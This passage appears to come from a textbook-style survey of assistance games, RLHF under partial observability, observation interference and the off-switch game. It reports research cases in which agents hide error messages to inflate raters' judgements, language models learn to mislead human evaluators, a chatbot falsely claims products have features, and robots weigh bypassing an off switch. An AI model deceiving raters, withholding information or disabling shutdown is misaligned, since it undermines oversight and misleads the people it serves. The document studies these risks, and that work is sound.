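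H2 therefore puts her block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one, although both positions were equally good for H0 when she wanted the tall shape.

R3 assumes that the person is H2, so it knows which shape she wants as soon as she places her block. It then completes that shape for the full reward of 2, whatever b was.

When b is below one third, the signal depends on the noise in R1. A perfectly reliable R1 would build the tall shape whatever the person did, so neither position would be better and no signal could arise. If R1 has a β of 10, a person who wants the wide shape gains only about 0.04 by putting her block at the side. If her own β were also 10, she would do so only 59% of the time. For the signal to remain clear, H2's reliability has to grow exponentially with R1's.

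One round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if the game is *action-separable*. H2's best actions for one goal must never be best for another, so that each goal has its own signal. The players must also be able to get as much reward while signalling as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. When both conditions hold, the robot can compute its policy about as quickly as if it already knew the goal.

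Ana's coffee game isn't action-separable, because signalling lowers the total from −39 to −41 if θ is 20. A game with more goals than human actions can't be action-separable either, because each goal needs its own action. The researchers leave for future work the case where one action is best for several goals and the robot has to narrow them down over several steps.

R3 also faces the objection of Milli and Dragan that a robot can misread people who aren't trying to teach it. In the block game with b = 0.25, the average rewards are:

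| | The person acts as if alone (H0) | The person signals (H2) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assumes she acts as if alone (R1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The robot assumes she signals (R3) | 1.25 | 2 |

R3 does worse with H0 because half the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side, and R3 then builds the wide one. On these numbers, R3 is the better choice if more than a third of people signal.

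*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that R3 gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. Someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from R1 when b is 0.25, but with R3 she can get either shape by choosing where to put her block. The researchers didn't test this argument with people. The argument seems strongest for someone who works with the robot often enough to learn how it interprets her. A person who uses the robot once may learn only that it built the wrong thing.

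### Planning with a fixed model of the human

If the human's policy is fixed in advance, there is no need to reason about how she will adapt to the robot. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the robot's best response to that policy is the same as solving a POMDP for the robot alone. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *assistance POMDP*.

The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), as it was for the coordinator, but the human is now part of the environment:

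P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = π(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′)

The robot chooses only its own actions. It sees the next state and the human's action, then updates its belief about θ using her policy π as the likelihood. When it is unsure, it still has reason to gather information or wait, because either can raise its expected reward.

However, this method finds only the robot's best response to a model of the human, not an optimal pair of policies. If Ana always takes the hall in the model, solving the POMDP can't reveal that she and the robot would do better if she signalled, because the model fixes her behaviour.

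### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues applied this approach to a much larger problem than earlier work had. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan, which is θ. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier experiments. The reward for placing or removing a block is 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

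They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. Trained in the usual way, the assistant built none of the house. It earned reward for the human's work as well as its own, so it was hard to tell which of its actions had helped. Early in training it usually placed blocks incorrectly, so it learned to do almost nothing. After several adjustments, it built 7% of the house.

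One of those adjustments rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them instead.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules. An assistant doesn't know what reward an action will earn, which depends on θ, or what state will follow, which depends on the human. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, or *heads*, all computed from the history of the game:

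- the policy head suggests which actions are worth considering
- the value head estimates the total future reward
- the reward-parameter head gives a probability for each type of block at each position in the plan
- the human-action head predicts what the human will do next

The search tries sequences of actions, using the last two heads to predict the rewards and the human's actions. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 that a wooden block belongs in an empty corner. Placing one there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability were 0.4 instead, the expected reward would be −0.2, so the assistant would be better off working elsewhere until the human's actions made the plan clearer.

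Training alternates between playing games with a simulated human and updating the network. The policy head learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the true plan and the human's actual moves, which are available after a simulated game. Because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had most recently trained on, training also penalises it for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

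They then tested the assistant on 1,000 games with plans it hadn't seen in training. It built 27% of the house. When the simulated human built alone, it needed 200 actions to place and break blocks and completed 71% of the plan. With the assistant, it needed 158, and the two together completed 80%. The assistant did just as well using only its policy head, so the improvement didn't come from extra computation during the test.

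### Choosing the simulated human

These figures come from games with the same simulated human that the assistant trained with. An assistant for real people needs a model that behaves like them, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. They then measured how well each model predicted people's actions, using cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions. Here are four of the models:

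| Model of the human | Cross-entropy when building alone | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational builder, but it predicted people's actions least accurately and built much faster than they do. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but small errors accumulated until the model fell far behind real people. The combination, called piKL, searches for actions that earn reward but stay close to those a person would take. It was nearly as accurate as pure imitation and built at close to human speed.

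Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with piKL generally did best, so they used one of these to compare AssistanceZero with *supervised fine-tuning*. They made the fine-tuned assistant by training a network to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, then training it further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. With a piKL human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. The fine-tuned assistant built 3% and reduced the human's actions only to 241.

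In the final experiment, real people built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant and with a human expert, in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

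AssistanceZero's responses to corrections impressed participants. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. A robot can interpret a broken block this way only if its model of the human predicts that people break blocks to correct mistakes. The recordings included sessions with a helper, so the models could learn how people behave when someone else is building too.

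The experiment provides good evidence that a model based on a few hours of recordings can be accurate enough to be useful. But the participants were building a Minecraft house from a definite plan, which they could see as a transparent overlay. Their actions might have been harder to interpret if they had been deciding what to build as they went.

### Learning what each other's actions mean

A fixed model can't describe two players who work out their signals as they go. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give guarantees for this case. In their repeated game, the human has a preference θ in each round and acts first, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. They measure the players' success by *assistance regret*:

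regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most. With α = 1, regret compares the players with that pair itself. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and prove that regret then grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Halving the bound on average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

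An example helps explain why the figure is only 63%. Suppose Ana wakes up in one of many moods, and the robot can make 30 different breakfasts, each suited to some of those moods. She can signal her mood only by putting out one of three cups. A pair of policies amounts to a choice of three breakfasts, one for each cup, and in the best pair these are the three that together suit the most moods. Computer scientists call finding those three the maximum coverage problem. The robot could check all 4,060 sets of three breakfasts, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of cups.

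A quick alternative is to pick the breakfast that suits the most moods, then the one that adds the most new moods, and so on. With k cups, each pick closes at least 1/k of the gap between the moods covered so far and the best possible coverage. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best coverage. This is always less than 1/e, so the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used his result to show that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in assistance games either, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems thought to have none. This limit applies to the worst case, and the players may do much better in a particular game.

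Like Malik's update, their algorithms use the fact that fixing the assistant's response to every signal determines the human's best signal for each θ. They therefore only have to optimise the assistant's policy. Adding a response helps less when the assistant already has many good ones, and these diminishing returns make a good approximation possible.

The players still have to coordinate without a shared controller. The human privately computes a good pair of policies from her past preferences and plays her half of it. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of her actions and learns from the rewards which response works best. The assistant can keep up because the human's algorithm changes its plan only about √T times. A learner that has to follow p changes has a total regret of about √(T × p), so the regret here is about √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). If the players agree in advance on a code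 that lets the human signal each new plan through a sequence of actions, the assistant doesn't have to learn the plan from rewards, and the regret grows only as √T.

The assistant can use any algorithm that follows changes well enough, but the human's task is harder. Ana would have to run an optimisation algorithm over every preference she has ever had and stick to its plan, even on mornings when another signal seemed better. The guarantees don't cover people who choose their signals in some other way.

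### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that can talk can ask questions instead of learning everything from the person's actions, but answering them takes the person's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation with a language model as an assistance game in which messages are actions and θ is what the user means by a request.

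Their method, REVOIR, asks a question only if the expected benefit is worth the cost. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation, which gives the assistant a belief. The assistant then simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, updates its belief and estimates how well it could act afterwards:

value of asking = average value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

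value of acting = average reward now + average gain from any correction − cost of acting and being corrected

It asks if the value of asking is higher.

Suppose Ana asks for coffee, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to her wanting milk in it. The right coffee is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Making it with milk is worth 0.6. Asking first ensures the right coffee but reduces its value by some amount q, so the robot should ask if q is less than 0.4. If Ana can send back a wrong cup and get the right one with a loss of 0.2, making it with milk is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the robot should ask only if q is less than 0.08.

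Mindermann's active inverse reward design chose questions by expected information gain, which ignores whether the answer would change what the robot does. For example, the robot may be very unsure whether Ana will drink her coffee at her desk or by the window. Asking her would provide a lot of information but wouldn't change what the robot makes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. It answered more accurately than language models that reasoned before deciding whether to ask for clarification. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on reducing uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. In a comparison using a smaller model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions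 and corrections in total when corrections were allowed than when the first answer was final. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think didn't reduce their total, and above a low level of effort they asked for very little clarification.

A second test was to plan meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, almost the same as a method that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

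Language models played the users in both tests. The assistant's model of the user differed from the one that generated the answers, and REVOIR also remained effective when the simulated user was inattentive. For the factual questions, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work. REVOIR plans only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

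The robot's belief covers only the interpretations that the language model generates. If they all include milk and Ana can't drink it, the robot will calculate that asking has no benefit. The robot can also be wrong about how she will react. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, and the robot assumes that Ana will send back a wrong cup, as the simulated users did with wrong answers. It values asking at 0.90 and acting at 0.92, so it makes the coffee with milk. If Ana is too polite to complain, the actual value of acting is only 0.6.

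## When the human and the assistant see different things

Suppose the robot carries coffee to the study while Ana is out, and she rates its work in the evening. One day it spills coffee on the carpet and moves a chair over the stain. She finds a tidy room and gives the robot a good rating, so a robot that learns from her ratings will learn to cover stains with chairs.

Companies train chatbots using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which raters compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward function to these choices, then train the system to maximise it. The usual model assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational and see everything the system did. But a chatbot may have read web pages that the raters never see, or written more code than they have time to check.

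Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this training produces when raters have only a partial view. Let G(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ, and o the part of it that the rater sees. Her belief B(τ | o) gives a probability to each trajectory that could have produced o. She judges what she sees by its average reward over these possibilities:

G_seen(o) = Σ B(τ | o) × G(τ)

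P(she prefers o to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G_seen(o) − G_seen(o′))))

The human's choices, like Ana's in the closed café example, depend on what she believes as well as what she wants. Developers who assume that she saw everything will mistake G_seen for the true reward, and the system will learn whatever behaviour looks best to her.

### A hidden error message

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success is worth 10 and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes this, so let a hidden failure lose 6.

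If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A failure that appears in the log has a total of −4. Hiding it therefore makes the outcome worse by 1 but makes it look better by 2. If half of all attempts succeed, the agent's options are:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True average reward | Average reward in the rater's eyes |
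|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on her feedback selects the last option. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the rater overestimate its performance more than she would overestimate the best policy's, so the agent looks better to her.

The rater could prevent this by being more suspicious. If she believed that a log with only the driver hid a failure with a probability above 5/6, logging errors would look better to her than hiding them. But suspicion can also lead to bad behaviour. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, and the rater is 90% sure that a log with only the driver hides a failure. The agent should stop, for a reward of 1, but stopping looks to her like −4.4. Trying with errors logged has an expected reward of −2.5, which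 she estimates correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because she rates an open attempt above a log that might hide a failure.

This is *overjustification*, in which the agent makes the rater underestimate it less but earns less true reward by doing so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

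They proved that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, provided that each state always looks the same to the rater. The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so it has a larger gap between how good it looks and how good it is. That gap equals the rater's average overestimation minus her average underestimation, so the selected policy must lead to more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on raters' comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

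### When the true reward can be recovered

Developers who knew exactly what the rater believed could look for a reward function that explains her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues proved that unlimited feedback then determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant and any changes to the reward that average out to zero, under her beliefs, for everything she could see.

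Such changes exist in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. We can raise the reward for success with errors suppressed and lower the reward for success without suppression in a way that keeps the rater's average the same. No comparison would reveal the change, but an agent trained on the new reward function could learn to hide errors, even though the developers had modelled the rater correctly.

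In another example, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy successfully leaves the same log as stopping after Python, because by default the log records only NumPy's errors. But the rater can recognise a failed NumPy installation both with and without Python, so the developers can compare those two logs to work out what Python is worth to her and, from that, what stopping after Python is worth. Since they know how likely she thinks each explanation of the ambiguous log is, they can then work out the value of installing NumPy.

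Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour. Modelling the rater's beliefs corrected the behaviour in all but one case, a version of the CUDA example. Another version produced the right behaviour despite the ambiguity, which they attribute to luck. They also proved that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

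Real raters' beliefs are hard to specify because they differ from person to person, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore represents a belief as a list of how strongly the rater thinks each of several features was present. It cites an experiment in which raters watched videos of a robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers know that the raters believed this, they can treat the raters' approval as evidence that grasping is good, and reward actual grasping.

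Raters also have beliefs about what an agent can do. When Ana sees a robot set off across the carpet with a full cup, she may approve if she thinks it has a steady grip and disapprove if she thinks it is clumsy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which such beliefs affected people's preferences. The usual assumption is that raters judge an action as if a perfect agent would carry on from there. The paper argues that they should instead have in mind roughly the best policy that training could produce.

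Sometimes the learning system is the one with a partial view. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that must estimate the hidden state using an approximate model of the environment. Errors in that model cause errors in the learner's beliefs about the state, which distort the features it uses to compare trajectories and therefore the reward it infers. The paper derives a bound on the total error.

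### Does approval mislead people in practice?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small language models. One model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged the models' output from both before and after RLHF.

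| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs people accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the few simple tests that people tried.

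In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems they found by examining the code. The reward models for the question task never received the text that the questions were about. The language model received only the beginning of it, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible. The programming task was affected less severely, with roughly a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

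When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and made other changes, including using a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. With the newer model and the shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text. The original authors replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation.

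A reward model that isn't given the text is in much the same position as Lang's rater, who sees only the log. Wen's experiment therefore still illustrates well what training on a partial view can do, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has that effect. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings.

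In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the rater can't see the future. A chatbot advised simulated customers who were choosing between three products and had to rely on it to learn their features. A customer scored −1 for buying a product that didn't meet their needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price. When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, the ratings rose while the customers' average score fell below zero. One customer wanted an 8K television, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three had that resolution when none did.

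One remedy is to simulate what happens after the purchase and show the rater the outcome before asking for a rating. The chatbot can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't influence a simulation that doesn't depend on what it told them. With this change, ratings and scores rose together. A language model played the customers and raters during training, but the new chatbot also did better on both measures in a study with real people. This method can correct a false belief only if the simulated outcome exposes it, so a customer misled about a television's resolution would still be satisfied if they never checked it.

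### Partially observable assistance games

The rater in RLHF only passes judgement. If she also had to act on what she saw, a helpful assistant would have a reason to keep her well informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this situation. They start from the assistance game, in which both players earn the human's reward but only she knows θ, and add two sets of possible observations and a function

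O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ)

This is the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ after their actions lead to state s′. Each player's policy can depend only on that player's own observations and actions. The model can describe many situations in which one player knows more than the other, such as an assistant deciding whether to let a less informed human switch it off. It is much harder to solve than the original game, because θ is no longer the only private information.

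In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine, with a 50% chance of success. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Logging is off by default. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. In the optimal policy pair, the assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

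Emmons and colleagues then ask whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as the human would ever keep information from her. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling information, but not vice versa.

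Interference is provably unnecessary if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine the assistant's. There is then always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never takes an interfering action. If an optimal pair does include such an action, we can replace it with the more informative alternative and have the human ignore the extra information, so that she behaves as before and the reward stays the same. For this to work, she must know when the assistant would have interfered, which she can work out only if it has seen nothing that she hasn't.

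### Passing on what the assistant knows

Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but she doesn't, and it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. A compatible version is worth 1 to her and any other is worth 0. If two of the five versions are compatible, picking at random from the full list is worth 0.4 on average. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, she is certain to get 1.

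Removing a version is an interfering action, because leaving the list alone would have shown her every available version. Yet the assistant interferes in every optimal policy pair in this game. The interference works even if she takes the list at face value and has never agreed on a code with the assistant.

Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages, there is always an optimal policy pair without interfering actions. In this example, the assistant could leave the list alone and tell her which versions are compatible. But the theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. Real people have limited time and may not understand an explanation of a software conflict.

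The filtered list also seems less like interference if we consider the assistant's whole policy. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the filtered list tells her which versions are both available and compatible, which she couldn't have worked out from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, by comparing how much she could learn from her observations under each policy if she knew which one the assistant was following. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair with no interference in this sense.

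At the policy level, failing to act can count as interference. Suppose the assistant knows that a door is locked. If it tried the handle, the only effect would be to show the human that the door is locked, so not trying it withholds information.

### Learning a preference

These theorems guarantee only that some optimal policy pair avoids interference, and that pair may require the human to behave in ways that no real person would. In another example, the human chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant later chooses one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), and a little about which company made the CPU. The assistant doesn't know her preferences. Getting what she wants is worth 1 in her own choice and 10 in the assistant's.

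Suppose a human is choosing between two computers, both CPU machines. If she knows this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant doesn't learn whether she prefers GPUs. The assistant can instead make one of them look like a GPU machine and see which she picks. If all preferences are equally likely, honesty gives an average total reward of 6, with 1 from the brand and 5 from the computer she gets later. Interfering gives her the wrong brand half the time but always leads to the right computer later, for an average of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

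She could get the same average of 10.5 without interference by using a code, such as picking the computer on the left if she prefers GPUs. But she would have to agree on the code with the assistant in advance and ignore the brands in front of her. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games every optimal policy pair requires either this kind of behaviour from the human or interference from the assistant, at the level of both actions and policies. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't help, because it needs information that only she has.

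If the human and the assistant can both send messages, there is an optimal policy pair in which she picks what she likes and the assistant doesn't interfere. It could just ask her whether she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues are more concerned with assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each one would be a burden.

### Easing a decision

An assistant can also have a reason to interfere if the human makes mistakes, even when neither player has private information. Suppose she has to run a command with one of two options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives both values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better option. After reading the summary, she values the better option at (1 + 7) / 2 = 4.

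If she always chose perfectly, she would average 4 either way. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the results are:

| What she reads | Value of the better option to her | Chance that she picks it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, when little is at stake | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when a lot is at stake | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual is worth (0.73 + 6.99) / 2 = 3.86 on average, compared with 3.93 for the summary. When she reads in the manual that little is at stake, she becomes careless and picks the worse option 27% of the time. With the summary, she stays fairly careful in every case.

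The advantage reverses if she is much less reliable. The summary is better only when β is above about 0.8. At β = 0.1, the manual is worth about 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because she makes so many mistakes that it is more important for her to know when 7 units are at stake. Emmons and colleagues proved that withholding this kind of information, which shows only how much better the best option is, always helps if β is high enough. Full information is at least as good if β is low enough.

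They suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't include its length or difficulty. The summary does better only because the Boltzmann model assumes that people choose less reliably when the options differ little in value. This is a fragile reason for an assistant to withhold information, since the gain is just 0.07 and depends on knowing β. A real person might also prefer to know that a choice hardly matters, so she can turn her attention to something else.

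### Why interference need not be deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can still form *calibrated* beliefs. This means, for example, that about 70% of the things she considers 70% likely are true. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions of CUDA, she can infer that a missing version is either unavailable or incompatible. She may not know which, but she has no false belief about it. If she doesn't know the policy, she may wrongly conclude that every missing version is unavailable, even though the filtered list still leads her to a good choice.

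The same distinction explains what went wrong in the first CUDA example. When a log showed only the driver, the rater thought the agent was equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. But the trained agent always tried to install CUDA, so such a log always meant a hidden failure. If she had known this, she would have valued the log at −5 instead of −2. She would then have valued hiding errors at 3, its true value, and logging them higher, at 3.5. Lang and colleagues show in general that a perfect reasoner who knows the policy gives feedback that matches the true reward on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

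Emmons and colleagues show that the human doesn't need to know the assistant's exact policy if she has accurate probabilities for the policies it might have. If the policy changes over time, she can keep up by knowing how it updates. Users of a commercial chatbot rarely know any of this, so in practice an assistant that interferes for their benefit may still give them false beliefs.

### Choosing between five products

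Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which interference has both a benefit and a cost. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some of them, and can hide products from her. She then picks from the rest according to the Boltzmann model, considering only the quality she can see.

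The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest expected value for the quality she can't see, counting it as 0.5 where the assistant can't see it either. Suppose the assistant sees this quality for two products. At the two extremes of human reliability, the average payoffs follow from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | The human picks at random | The human always picks the best visible quality |
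|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If she picks at random, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. If she is reliable, hiding one product helps slightly, but hiding more discards too much of what she knows. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in 30,000 simulated games for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100.

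They also varied how much the assistant could see. When it had no private observations, hiding any product lowered the payoff, in line with their theorem. The more it could see, the more it was worth hiding. If it sees all five products and she always picks the best visible quality, hiding two or three raises the average payoff from 1.33 to 1.42. But if it could tell her what it saw and she took that into account, the average would be 1.48.

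No people took part in these simulations, and the simulated human never considered why a product was missing. Emmons and colleagues note that AI assistants already search the web and return only a summary, and that they might withhold information for both good and bad reasons. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold information and let the user override that choice. The list of CUDA versions, for example, could end with the number of versions removed and a button to show them.

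## Whether uncertainty about the reward makes an assistant accept being switched off

An off switch is the simplest way for Ana to overrule her robot, but a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable it. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a robot will leave the switch alone if it is trying to earn reward for Ana and is unsure what she wants. This is the best-known safety argument for assistants that are uncertain about the reward.

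### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to Ana. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, for a reward of U
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0
- tell Ana what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off

If Ana always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0). Without her, the robot can get only the average of U, by acting, or 0, by switching itself off. Waiting can't be worse than either, because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 for every possible U. Compared with the better of the two, the robot gains

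gain from waiting = min(P(U > 0) × average U when positive, P(U < 0) × average loss when negative)

This is above zero unless the robot is already sure whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the robot wants to clear a pile of papers off Ana's desk. With probability 0.6 they are rubbish and clearing them is worth 10. Otherwise she needs them and clearing them is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because she stops the robot whenever she needs the papers, and the outcome is then worth 0 instead of −10.

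The robot gains by waiting only because Ana's decision depends on U. If a power cut switched it off at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot should act at once.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose Ana makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether or not she needs the papers. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

The robot should act alone if p is above 0.4. If it becomes 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10p, so the threshold falls to 0.05. In this example, the robot should wait only if Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is.

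Sometimes a machine should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × average slope − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. A correction is a decision by the person that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they happened at random. As the robot becomes certain of U, σ² shrinks to zero and only the loss remains, so a robot that is certain never waits for a person who might make a mistake.

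If Ana is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she will make a mistake about the papers only about once in 22,000 decisions, because so much is at stake. The robot should then wait until it is more than 99.995% sure. But the Boltzmann model leaves out many causes of serious mistakes, such as a false belief about what is in the pile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

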